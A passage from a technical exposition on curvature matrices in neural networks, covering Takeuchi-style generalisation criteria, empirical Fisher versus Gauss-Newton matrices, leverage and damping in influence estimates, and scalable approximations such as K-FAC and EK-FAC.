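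High alignment is weaker evidence than it appears, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the cosine. For example, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(10, 1) have a cosine of 0.996. With the first as H and the second as C, tr(H⁻¹C) is 11, compared with 2 if the matrices were equal. The second direction contributes 10 of that 11 but has little effect on the cosine.

The criterion tracked the generalisation gap closely across all the models and data sets, whereas the trace of H alone was much more weakly related to it. In a separate experiment with 2,000 SVHN images, Thomas and colleagues varied the width of a one-hidden-layer network from 8 to 100 units, and then the share of corrupted labels from 0% to 100%. The criterion matched the gap better than the parameter count or a measure of the model's sensitivity to its inputs did.

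They also tried two versions that take less computation. The first replaces H with F, giving tr(F⁻¹C), and lost almost no accuracy. The second, tr(C)/tr(F), needs no matrix inverse. It worked best for large gaps and overestimated small ones. If C were exactly αF, the first would equal α times the number of directions retained in the inverse, and the second would equal α. The second therefore measures only the relative scale of the two matrices and does not depend on their eigenvectors. The paper multiplies tr(C)/tr(F) by the number of parameters when C = αF, which appears to be a mistake.

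Thomas and colleagues computed H and C on test data, which is an important limitation. The choice follows the theory, which defines both matrices over the whole population, but anyone with labelled test data can measure the gap directly. Much of the trace ratio's success may also come from the test labels. In the earlier logistic example, if five of the 100 predictions made at 0.99 are wrong, the weight in M is about five times the weight in F. The ratio therefore rises when a model is overconfident on new data, as overfitted models often are.

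*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* offers a related explanation. With few classes there are few outlier eigenvalues, so the bulk dominates both traces and the ratio does not capture the separation between class means. The paper proves that in multinomial logistic regression the bulk eigenvalues grow with misclassification. The ratio may therefore track the gap partly because it reflects the error rate.

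### Tests on larger networks

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 5,000 models with 12 architectures, including VGG-16, an image classifier with about 134 million parameters. For each architecture and data set, they computed the correlation across training settings between the estimated criterion and the gap. The table shows some of the results.

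| Network | Data | p/n | Correlation of tr(C)/tr(F) with gap | Correlation of tr(F⁻¹C) with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | Shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.77 | −0.68 |
| Three layers, skip connections | Shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.35 | −0.33 |
| Three linear layers, skip connections | Shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Simple convolutional | MNIST | 269 | 0.76 | Not computed |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.98 | Not computed |
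| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.93 | Not computed |

Naganuma and colleagues conclude that the criterion works near the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network changes so little during training that its outputs are almost linear in its parameters. They used a high p/n as a rough sign of this regime but did not measure how much the networks changed during training. The networks with high p/n also differ from the small ones in architecture and data. The linear network with skip connections has a correlation of 0.90 even though its p/n is only 0.02, which suggests that linearity matters more than the number of parameters.

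For the large networks, Naganuma and colleagues could compute only the trace ratio and a version that uses the diagonals of the matrices. The exact Hessian of ResNet-8 would have needed more than 200 terabytes of memory. The high correlations therefore support these approximations but don't show whether the full eigendecomposition predicts anything further. They also estimated the criterion from held-out validation data, so their results share the limitation of the earlier tests. A correlation of 0.98 shows that the criterion orders the models well, but it doesn't show that the criterion predicts the size of the gap.

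*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks many generalisation measures, including the criterion, on CIFAR-10 and corrupted versions of its images. No family of measures was reliable throughout. According to Naganuma and colleagues, information criteria in this benchmark often had negligible predictive power on the clean images but could be highly predictive on the corrupted ones.

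The difference in method may partly explain why the results on clean images conflict. Nakai and colleagues compared the rankings of models that differed in only one training setting. Naganuma and colleagues pooled all the settings for an architecture, so a few settings with very large gaps could have produced a high correlation.

### When the Hessian is singular

The criterion needs enough data for θ̂ to be close to θ*. Like the influence formula, it also needs a unique minimum and an invertible H. A neural network does not meet these last two conditions, however much data there is. The minimum is not unique because swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and H has zero eigenvalues because some parameter changes have no effect on the outputs.

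In the neural tangent kernel regime, F shares its non-zero eigenvalues with a smaller kernel matrix, just as M does with the Gram matrix. On a finite training set, F also has zero eigenvalues whenever p exceeds the size of the kernel matrix, as it does in very wide networks, so F is not invertible in that case. Naganuma and colleagues argue that F is invertible because it has the same eigenvalues as the kernel matrix, which is invertible, but this overlooks the zero eigenvalues.

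Directions with exactly zero curvature need not cause trouble if F replaces H and both F and C come from the same examples. Softmax gives every label a positive probability, so if F has zero curvature along a direction, the gradient for every possible label, including the actual one, is orthogonal to it. C then has no variance there either, and a pseudoinverse can leave the direction out. This argument fails if F comes from the training data and C from the test data, because a test gradient can have a component in a direction where every training gradient has none.

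Small and negative Hessian eigenvalues are harder to handle. A direction with c = 0.01 and h = 0.0001 contributes 100 to tr(H⁻¹C), as much as 100 ordinary directions with c = h. A small error in h changes that contribution greatly, and a negative h makes it negative, which is impossible for a variance. Nilsen and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks from different random weights and found that the largest Hessian eigenvalues were stable, while the smallest varied widely and were often negative despite the weight penalty. They replaced the unreliable eigenvalues with values close to the penalty constant.

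Thomas and colleagues instead discarded every eigenvalue below a thousandth of the largest. Lower cut-offs sometimes made the criterion very noisy, and higher ones made it far too small. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses a relative cut-off of one ten-thousandth for a similar inversion. The predicted gap therefore depends on the cut-off, which the theory does not determine.

A penalty on the weights can make the problem well defined. Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, analysed linear regression with more features than examples and a penalty of strength α. For new labels at the same inputs, they show that the gap, summed over the examples and measured in units of log-likelihood, is

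Σ_k λ_k / (λ_k + α)

where λ_k are the eigenvalues of the average outer product of the feature vectors. This is the same sum that counts the directions left active by damping. Zero eigenvalues contribute nothing, so the result is finite even when the unpenalised matrix has no inverse. The formula gives no extra weight to noisy directions because the analysis assumes the same known noise variance for every example.

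Okuno and Yano estimate this gap without second derivatives by adding random noise to gradient descent and measuring how much each training example's log-likelihood varies as the parameters move. They prove that the exact version of this variance approaches the gap in their linear setting, and test the approximation on neural networks with more than a thousand parameters.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, avoid inverting a Hessian by following the whole training run. They express the expected generalization gap as each example's influence on itself, averaged over the examples and accumulated during training. They also derive an optimiser rule that updates a parameter only if its squared mean gradient exceeds the gradient variance divided by b − 1, where b is the batch size. They use a large gradient variance as a sign that an update may not carry over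 to new data, and the rule doesn't involve the curvature.

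## What breaks when the model can fit every training example?

When an overparameterised model fits its training data almost perfectly, the empirical Fisher M shrinks towards zero faster than the curvature does. With more parameters than examples, M also has no inverse, and its pseudoinverse typically gives every training example a leverage of 1. Undamped influence estimates based on M then tend to rank the examples that the model fits best highest, whereas estimates based on the Gauss-Newton matrix tend to rank those it fits worst highest. Damping can restore the Gauss-Newton ranking, but only if it is large enough to outweigh much of M. M approximates the curvature better in directions that many examples share.

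### M shrinks faster than the curvature

For a model with one output, J_i is the gradient of the output on example i. Under squared error, the loss gradient is g_i = r_i J_i, where r_i is the residual, so M is the average of r_i² J_i J_iᵀ. The Fisher information F is the average of J_i J_iᵀ.

If every residual shrinks to a tenth of its size and the J_i stay the same, M shrinks to a hundredth of its size and F does not change. Kunstner and colleagues point out that at a perfect fit, M is zero while F equals the Hessian.

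Under cross-entropy, both matrices shrink as the model fits the training examples, but M shrinks faster. Let P be the probability that a binary classifier assigns to an example's correct label. The example's weight is (1 − P)² in M and P(1 − P) in F, so its weight in F is P/(1 − P) times as large.

| P | Weight in M | Weight in F | Ratio of F to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |
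| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 999 |

The gap arises because F also averages over the wrong label, which never occurs in the training data but contributes 99% of F when P = 0.99.

As the model comes to fit every training example, the difference between the two weights goes to zero only because both weights do. Their ratio grows without limit, and this ratio matters when an influence estimate divides by the matrix. The claim that M approaches F when the model fits the data well is therefore misleading here.

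A softmax classifier never matches its training labels exactly. Zhang, Yang and Tu note in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the labels are fixed, so the model's probabilities match them only if it assigns probability 1 to the label of every example. That would require infinitely large weights. With squared error, a network can reach a residual of exactly zero at finite weights.

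A penalty on large weights also keeps M above zero, because the mean gradient is then generally nonzero when training stops. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) shows that gradient noise persists even at a global minimum of the penalised loss and need not be proportional to the Hessian.

If all residuals fall to a tenth of their size, g_i falls to a tenth and M to a hundredth. An undamped influence estimate for a fixed query then becomes ten times larger with M but ten times smaller with F.

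Gradient descent trains a two-parameter linear model on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels 1 and 2. Both parameters start at zero, and training stops when the second prediction reaches 1.99, so the residual is −0.01. Without the second example, the second parameter would have stayed at zero, and the model's prediction for (0, 1) would be 1.99 lower. The influence formula estimates a drop of 0.01 with the Gauss-Newton matrix and 100 with M.

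As the fit improves, the first estimate goes to zero and the second goes to infinity, while the true drop approaches 2. Zero is the correct derivative at a perfect fit, because slightly reweighting an example the model already fits does not move the minimum. But it predicts the effect of removing the example poorly, because no other example constrains the second parameter.

### Every leverage becomes 1

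When the model has more parameters than training examples, M has zero eigenvalues and so has no inverse, regardless of how well the model fits the data. The pseudoinverse can leave out the directions with zero eigenvalues without losing any part of the training gradients, so the difficulty comes from the remaining directions.

Suppose the n training gradients are linearly independent. Hu and colleagues expect M's rank to be about n in overparameterised models, which amounts to nearly the same thing. The Gram matrix K = GGᵀ then has an inverse, and the pseudoinverse of M is

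M⁺ = n Gᵀ K⁻² G

Multiplying by the gradients on both sides gives

G M⁺ Gᵀ / n = K K⁻² K = I

The diagonal entries of this matrix are the leverages, so every example has a leverage of exactly 1. This agrees with the earlier result that the leverages sum to the rank of M, which is n here.

The off-diagonal entries, which are the undamped influence estimates between different training examples, are all zero, so even two nearly identical photographs would have no estimated influence on each other. If two examples have exactly the same gradient, (1, 0), each has a leverage of ½. Changing one gradient to (1, 0.001) raises both leverages to 1, because the two vectors are now linearly independent. Damping of δ = 0.001 brings the leverages back to about ½.

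*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* contains a formula that explains the limit. For linear regression, the paper compares an example's leverage h with a, the same expression computed from a matrix that leaves the example out. The two are related by

h = a / (1 + a)

The less the other examples constrain the direction, the larger a becomes. When a is 1, 9 or 99, the leverage h is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. When part of the example's vector lies outside the span of the other examples' vectors, a is infinite and h is 1.

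The derivation requires only that the g_i be linearly independent, so it applies to any curvature matrix that is an average of outer products with one independent vector per example. For squared error with one output, the Gauss-Newton matrix has this form, with J_i in place of g_i. Each J_i then has a leverage of 1, and an example's undamped Gauss-Newton score on itself, divided by n, is r_i². For a binary classifier, the corresponding score with F is (1 − P)/P. These scores differ between examples only because the fit differs, so they contain no information about whether an input is unusual.

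The correction for removing a whole example divides the estimated shift by 1 − h, so it also fails when the leverage h is 1. A weight penalty keeps h below 1. If we add the penalty (0.01/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss in the two-parameter example, the second prediction is 1.96, and removing its example still reduces it to zero. The ordinary estimate of this drop, using the penalised Hessian, is about 0.04. The leverage is about 0.98, and dividing the estimate by 1 − h gives the true drop of 1.96.

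*Rescaled Influence Functions* tested this correction with logistic regression on images, text and audio, removing 0.1% to 5% of the training examples at a time. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, while the corrected ones stayed close to the results of retraining. On a data set of 1,800 images of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each, the ordinary estimates became accurate only under a strong weight penalty. On film reviews, they became less accurate as the number of examples fell towards the number of features. These estimates used the Hessian, so the failure is not specific to M.

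### The best-fitted examples rank highest

Leverage is an example's score on itself, and scores for other queries can still differ when every leverage is 1. To compare these scores under M and F, take squared error with one output, independent J_i and no residual equal to zero. The query gradient g_q may have a part outside the span of the J_i, but that part has no effect on either score. Write the rest as a combination of the J_i:

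Σ_j b_j J_j

The leverage result for F means that J_jᵀF⁺J_i is n when j = i and zero otherwise. Since g_i = r_i J_i, the Gauss-Newton estimate is

g_qᵀF⁺g_i = n r_i b_i

For M, substitute J_j = g_j/r_j, so that the combination becomes Σ_j (b_j/r_j) g_j. By the same result for M,

g_qᵀM⁺g_i = n b_i / r_i

The second estimate is 1/r_i² times the first. The two matrices therefore rank the examples in the same order if all the residuals have the same size, but can rank them in opposite orders if the sizes differ.

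For a binary classifier, the same steps give a factor of P/(1 − P). The table compares two examples with equal b_i, ignoring signs and the common factor n b_i.

| Loss | Example | Score with F | Score with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Residual 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Squared error | Residual 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Cross-entropy | P = 0.9 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Cross-entropy | P = 0.99 | 1.01 | 100 |

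Under squared error, the worse-fitted example scores ten times higher than the better-fitted one with F, but ten times lower with M. Under cross-entropy, the two examples score almost the same with F, but the worse-fitted one again scores ten times lower with M. The reversal occurs because an example that is the only one with a gradient in some direction determines M's eigenvalue there, so its residual appears once in the numerator of the score and squared in the denominator.

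Fine-tuning experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that uneven fits matter in larger models too. As training progressed, the ratio of the longest to the shortest gradient in a batch grew, and steps preconditioned with M became poorer approximations to the natural gradient. With near-zero damping, they were worse approximations than plain gradient steps for most tasks and stages of training. A vision transformer trained with M on CIFAR-100, an image data set with 100 classes, reached 31.0% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for plain stochastic gradient descent. These results concern optimisation, but influence estimates that invert M are sensitive to short gradients in the same way.

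Wu and colleagues' correction also has a matrix form, which divides each outer product g_i g_iᵀ by the squared slope of the loss with respect to the model's outputs. For squared error with one output, the divisor is r_i² and the result is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix. For a binary classifier with a single logit, every example has a weight of 1, whereas its weight in F is P(1 − P). The corrected matrix still has only one vector per example, so its rank is at most n and the leverages are unchanged.

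Scaling gradients to unit length does not solve the problem either. Sindlinger and colleagues evaluated TrackStar, an influence method for language models whose curvature matrix averages the outer products of compressed gradients without subtracting the mean. They normalised the scores to keep very long gradients from dominating. Suppose we multiply each gradient by the square root of M⁺ and then scale it to length 1. When every leverage is 1, the multiplied gradients already have equal lengths, so scaling leaves M's ranking unchanged. The same procedure with the Gauss-Newton matrix removes the residual from the score. After scaling, M still favours the example with residual 0.01 by a factor of ten, while the Gauss-Newton matrix treats the two examples equally.

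This extreme case need not apply to TrackStar. Sindlinger and colleagues used samples of five million sentences. If each compressed gradient has fewer than five million entries, the gradients cannot all be linearly independent, so their leverages can differ. A language model trained on a large corpus may also be far from fitting every sentence.

### What damping repairs

Adding δ to every eigenvalue makes M invertible and brings the leverages below 1. To see what happens to the ranking, suppose the J_i are orthogonal and have length 1. Example i then has its own eigenvector, with eigenvalue r_i²/n in M, and its score is

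n b_i r_i / (r_i² + nδ)

The table shows this score for the examples with residuals 0.1 and 0.01, again without the factor n b_i.

| nδ | Residual 0.1 | Residual 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 9.9 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.010 |

The ranking of the two examples reverses when nδ equals the product of their residuals, 0.001. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, the first example scores ten times higher than the second at every value of δ, because all the matrix's eigenvalues are equal.

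The score with M rises with the size of the residual up to √(nδ), then falls as the fit gets worse. To reproduce the Gauss-Newton order for every pair of examples, nδ must exceed the product of the two largest residuals. If those residuals are similar, δ must be at least about as large as M's largest eigenvalue. A δ this large exceeds most of M's eigenvalues, so the score is close to a plain dot product. In this setting, no value of δ both restores the order and keeps M useful as a curvature matrix. The conflict is less severe for real gradients because they share directions.

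If δ is set to a tenth of the mean of the two non-zero eigenvalues, nδ is about 0.0005 and the better-fitted example still scores higher, by 16.5 to 9.5. A fixed δ has a different drawback. When all residuals fall to a tenth of their size, M's eigenvalues fall to a hundredth, so a δ that was a tenth of an eigenvalue becomes ten times as large as it. The same δ can therefore leave M almost unchanged early in training and outweigh it later. Wu and colleagues found that the best damping for M varied greatly between tasks and stages of training.

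Damping restores differences in leverage. In the orthogonal example, the damped leverage is r_i²/(r_i² + nδ), which gives about 0.91 and 0.09 when nδ = 0.001. But these values depend on δ and on how well the model fits each example, while the undamped leverage depends on neither.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. They randomly perturb the parameters around a checkpoint and measure how the losses on two examples vary together. This covariance exists even where the Hessian has no inverse. But the method needs a term that keeps the parameters near the checkpoint, so someone still has to choose a constant.

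Lee and colleagues also found that a training example's influence depends on the checkpoint. They trained a small linear network to predict the features of animals and plants. Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" and comparing losses at each stage showed a similar pattern. An estimate from the final parameters alone would not show this reversal.

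### Where M still follows the curvature

Two matrices can share eigenvectors, or agree on the relative size of their eigenvalues, even as one of them shrinks towards zero. Zhang, Yang and Tu begin by comparing units. Doubling the loss doubles the Hessian but quadruples the gradient covariance, because the covariance contains products of two gradients. If the two matrices are proportional, the ratio of the covariance to the Hessian must therefore have the units of a loss. That ratio can't be a universal constant, but the matrices could still be proportional at a particular checkpoint.

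For squared error, the loss itself can supply the missing unit. In Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, the derivation neglects the mean gradient and gives, near a minimum and for batches of one example,

C ≈ 2L H

where C is the gradient covariance and L is the average of half the squared residuals, so 2L is the mean squared residual. The derivation assumes that an example's loss is uncorrelated with the outer product J_i J_iᵀ. Mori and colleagues consider this plausible for large networks, where J_i behaves like a random vector, and report that it held approximately throughout training in their experiments.

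If the J_i are linearly independent, the assumption holds exactly only if all the residuals have the same size. Suppose M = kF. Because the J_i are independent, for any example i there is a vector w with w·J_i = 1 and w·J_j = 0 for every other j. Multiplying both matrices by w gives r_i² J_i = k J_i, so r_i² = k for every example.

The assumption can still be nearly true in directions that many examples share, because averaging evens out the differences between their residuals. Suppose half of 100 examples have residuals of 0.1 and half have residuals of 0.01. If all the J_i have the same projection on some direction, M's mean square there is F's multiplied by the mean squared residual, 0.00505. In a direction that only one example uses, the factor is that example's squared residual, either 0.01 or 0.0001, which is about twice the mean or a fiftieth of it.

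Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reject Mori and colleagues' formula as a description of the whole covariance but prove a weaker form of it. (They call the Gauss-Newton matrix the "empirical Fisher".) In the notation used here, they study

tr(MF) / (2L tr(F²))

which is 1 if M = 2L F. They prove that this ratio stays within constant bounds for linear models and for certain two-layer networks, and can be close to 1 for ordinary linear models with high-dimensional inputs. The bounds do not depend on the number of parameters. The proofs assume normally distributed inputs, and the two-layer result requires an activation function whose slope never reaches zero, which excludes ordinary ReLU.

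This ratio, like the cosine between two matrices, depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, so we can learn little from it about the inverse. Wang and Wu also prove a result for individual fixed directions, but only for linear models.

Zhang, Yang and Tu wrote C in the eigenbasis of the Hessian H for trained networks. C would be diagonal in this basis if the two matrices shared all their eigenvectors. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average absolute correlation between gradient components along different eigenvectors was about 0.07, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of C. These averages cover the leading 100 eigenvectors, where other studies had already found alignment. The remaining correlations were concentrated in the rows and columns of the largest eigenvalues. Another standard measure, the size of CH − HC, was sometimes no smaller than for a random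 rotation. They attribute this to the measure's heavy weighting of the entries in those rows and columns.

They then found that the variance of the gradients along each Hessian eigenvector was roughly proportional to h^γ, where h is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The table gives the range of fitted exponents γ for tasks with three, six and ten classes.

| Data | Network | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
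|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.96 to 1.07 | 1.14 to 1.22 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.98 to 1.03 | 1.31 to 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 1.00 to 1.12 | 1.27 to 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 1.00 to 1.04 | 1.08 to 1.10 |

The cross-entropy models classified every training example correctly, and the squared-error models more than 95% of them, so the experiments are close to the regime where M vanishes. Under squared error, M keeps roughly the right relative scale along the leading eigenvectors, though its overall scale is wrong, but under cross-entropy it exaggerates the differences between them. With an exponent of 1.5, two Hessian eigenvalues that differ by a factor of 100 correspond to variances that differ by a factor of 1,000. An influence estimate that divides by M would therefore give the flatter direction ten times too much weight relative to the steeper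 one.

Zhang, Yang and Tu explain the exponents with a theory in which C is proportional to the average of the squared per-example Hessians, while H is the average of the per-example Hessians. The theory treats the difference between two similar examples of the same class as a small change in a layer's weights. It assumes that such pairs have similar activations, that each example's gradient is small relative to its curvature, and that the equivalent weight changes are nearly uncorrelated and equally large in all directions. If the per-example Hessians also have no negative eigenvalues, then along each eigenvector of H, with eigenvalue h, the value of C lies between a multiple of h² and a multiple of h.

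From these bounds they conclude that any power law must have an exponent between 1 and 2. This follows only if the power law continues down to arbitrarily small eigenvalues. Over a finite range, the bounds also allow exponents slightly outside that interval, such as the measured 0.96.

To find out why the two losses give different results, Zhang, Yang and Tu replaced each example's largest curvature eigenvalue with an average value. This hardly affected the squared-error results, but it moved the cross-entropy exponents towards 1. So under cross-entropy, the examples with the most curvature also line up best with the leading Hessian eigenvectors. They leave the mechanism open, but the weights for a binary classifier suggest one. For a well-fitted example, the weight is about 1 − P in F and (1 − P)² in M. The exponent would be 2 if directions differed only in how confidently the model fits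 their examples, and 1 if every direction had the same mix of confident and less confident examples.

The power laws come from single fully connected layers, and the exponent varied between layers of the same network. When several layers were analysed together, their eigenvalues did not always follow one power law. The squared-error networks also applied softmax before the loss, so their outputs were not linear in the final scores. Most importantly for influence estimates, the fits used only the largest 200 to 1,500 eigenvalues of layers with about 2,500 weights, so they left out the nearly flat directions, which an undamped inverse weights most heavily.

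## How is the decomposition computed for large models?

The empirical Fisher M has a row and a column for every parameter, so no computer can store it for a model with billions of parameters. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its block of M has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes 1.1 petabytes, and a standard eigendecomposition of the block takes on the order of 5 × 10²¹ operations. Researchers therefore use a small sample of examples, compute only a few eigenvectors, assume a simpler structure for the matrix, or reduce the dimension of the gradients first. They also choose whether to compute the gradients with the actual labels, which gives M, or with labels sampled from the model, which gives the Fisher information F.

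### A small sample of examples

The Gram matrix K gives M's non-zero eigenvalues exactly, and for 1,000 examples it has only a million entries, whatever the size of the model. The obstacle is storing the gradients needed to compute it. A single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per number (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*), so a thousand take up 16 TB. A program can save memory by holding a few gradients at a time and recomputing the rest, but this takes longer.

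Linear layers allow a shortcut. Such a layer multiplies its vector of input activations, a, by a matrix of weights. Let b be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. By the chain rule, the derivative for the weight from input j to output i is b_i a_j, so the layer's gradient is the outer product b aᵀ. The dot product of two such gradients is

(a₁·a₂)(b₁·b₂)

The example layer's gradient can therefore be stored as 8,192 numbers per training example instead of 16.8 million. In a language model, the gradient for a text is a sum of one outer product per token, so this method saves no space once the text reaches 2,048 tokens.

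With the actual labels, this method decomposes M exactly for the sampled examples, but it misses any direction found only in the other examples' gradients, and its smallest eigenvalues are unreliable.

### A few eigenvectors at a time

Iterative methods never build the matrix. They only multiply it by vectors, and for M the product is

Mx = (1/n) Σ_i g_i (g_i·x)

A program can compute Mx by going through the examples one by one, keeping only x, the current gradient and a running total in memory. Power iteration, the simplest method that uses these products, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by M. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along every eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component along the leading eigenvector gradually comes to dominate. Ten multiplications increase the first component relative to the second by a factor of 59,049 if the top two eigenvalues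 are 9 and 3, but by only about 11% if they are 1 and 0.99.

The Lanczos and Arnoldi algorithms combine the successive matrix-vector products and converge faster, but they too find isolated outliers much more easily than eigenvectors in the bulk. Each eigenvector has one entry per model parameter, so 100 eigenvectors of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 1.6 TB at two bytes per entry.

Computing products with M or the Hessian requires the actual labels, but computing products with the Gauss-Newton matrix requires no labels when the loss is squared error or cross-entropy.

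Other iterative methods skip the eigenvectors and compute the inverse curvature matrix times the query gradient directly. LiSSA, which Koh and Liang used, adds up successive terms of a series. After t steps of size α, its estimate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has reached a fraction

1 − (1 − α(λ + δ))^t

of the final value, where δ is the damping. The step size must stay below 1/(λ_max + δ), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. At that limit, a direction whose damped eigenvalue is a thousandth of the largest has reached only 63% of its final value after 1,000 steps. Stopping early therefore acts as extra damping, mainly on the small eigenvalues, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. LiSSA can need thousands of steps, and it starts again for every query.

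### K-FAC: two small matrices per layer

Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. It uses the outer-product form of a layer's gradient. Stacking the columns of b aᵀ into one long vector gives a ⊗ b, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first factor by the whole of the second. The outer product of this vector with itself also splits into two factors:

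(a ⊗ b)(a ⊗ b)ᵀ = aaᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ

The layer's block of the curvature matrix is the average of this expression over the examples. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

average of (aaᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ B

where A is the average of aaᵀ and B is the average of bbᵀ. The two sides are equal if the activations and the output gradients are independent. Martens and Grosse call the step a "major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. In a small digit classifier, it nevertheless reproduced the coarse structure of F.

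For the example layer, A and B have 16.8 million entries each. Together they take up 134 MB, compared with 1.1 petabytes for the full block. They also give its approximate eigenvectors. If Av = αv and Bw = βw, then

(A ⊗ B)(v ⊗ w) = Av ⊗ Bw = αβ (v ⊗ w)

so v ⊗ w is an eigenvector with eigenvalue αβ. The 4,096 eigenvectors of A and the 4,096 of B form 16.8 million pairs, which is a complete set. Decomposing the two small matrices takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations instead of 5 × 10²¹.

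Each of these eigenvectors, written as a change to the weight matrix, has the form w vᵀ. The change responds to one input pattern, v, and alters the outputs along one pattern, w. This makes the basis convenient for editing weights, but the exact eigenvectors of M or F need not have this form.

The usual version of K-FAC also ignores how the gradients of different layers are related. Suppose two layers each have a direction with eigenvalue 4, and every example's gradient has the same projection on both. The true eigenvalues for the two directions together are 8 and 0, but K-FAC gives 4 and 4. Combining the eigenvalues from each layer therefore doesn't give the spectrum of the whole model.

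Damping can distort the small eigenvalues further. The direct method adds δ to every product αβ. Martens and Grosse instead add a constant to each factor, which keeps the result a single Kronecker product. If both constants are √δ, the damped eigenvalue becomes (α + √δ)(β + √δ). With δ = 0.01, α = 10 and β = 0, this is 1.01 instead of the intended 0.01, which would reduce this direction's contribution to an influence estimate about a hundredfold. Martens and Grosse found that separate damping often worked better in their optimiser, for reasons they could not fully explain.

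### EK-FAC: the same eigenvectors with new eigenvalues

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) proposed EK-FAC in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue αβ with the mean squared projection of the gradients on v ⊗ w. When every gradient is a single outer product, this is

(1/n) Σ_i (a_i·v)² (b_i·w)²

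K-FAC estimates each eigenvalue by multiplying the mean of the first square by the mean of the second, whereas EK-FAC averages their product. EK-FAC uses the same formula that gives the eigenvalues of M, but applies it to approximate eigenvectors.

Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and two training examples. The first example has a = (2, 0) and b = (1, 0), and the second has a = (0, 1) and b = (0, 2). Then A = diag(2, ½) and B = diag(½, 2).

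| Weight | K-FAC eigenvalue | EK-FAC eigenvalue | Exact eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

K-FAC assigns its largest eigenvalue to a weight for which both gradients are zero, because the first input and the second output's gradient are each often large, but never on the same example. EK-FAC corrects this error completely.

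EK-FAC can't correct wrong eigenvectors. Suppose instead that a and b are both (2, 1) in the first example and both (2, −1) in the second. The gradients are (4, 2, 2, 1) and (4, −2, −2, 1), and the exact eigenvalues are 17, 8, 0 and 0, with two zeros because two gradients span only two dimensions. K-FAC and EK-FAC both give 16, 4, 4 and 1, which implies curvature in all four dimensions.

Using EK-FAC also changes the leverages. Without damping, each of the two examples has a leverage of 1 under the exact matrix, which is the maximum, but a leverage of 2 under the EK-FAC matrix. In general, the undamped EK-FAC leverages add up to the number of non-zero EK-FAC eigenvalues, which can far exceed n, so they no longer measure how far an example alone accounts for the direction of its gradient.

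George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC's eigenvalues give the smallest total squared error possible in K-FAC's basis, so EK-FAC is never a worse approximation than K-FAC by that measure. They also warn that EK-FAC's inverse, which influence estimates use, is not guaranteed to be closer to the true inverse than K-FAC's.

The corrected eigenvalues add another 16.8 million numbers for the example layer, bringing the total to about 50 million, or three times the number of weights. Layers with different numbers of inputs and outputs need more storage per weight. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, EK-FAC stores 5.25 numbers per weight. Grosse and colleagues saved memory on their largest models by dividing each layer's matrices into smaller blocks.

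In a language model, a layer's gradient for a text is the sum of its tokens' gradients. For a text of 512 tokens, the mean squared projection onto an eigenvector is 512 times the single-token value if the tokens' contributions are unrelated, and 512² = 262,144 times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and B as though tokens were independent, then re-estimated the eigenvalues from the gradients of whole texts. The new eigenvalues account for the relation between tokens, but the eigenvectors do not. They covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and left out attention.

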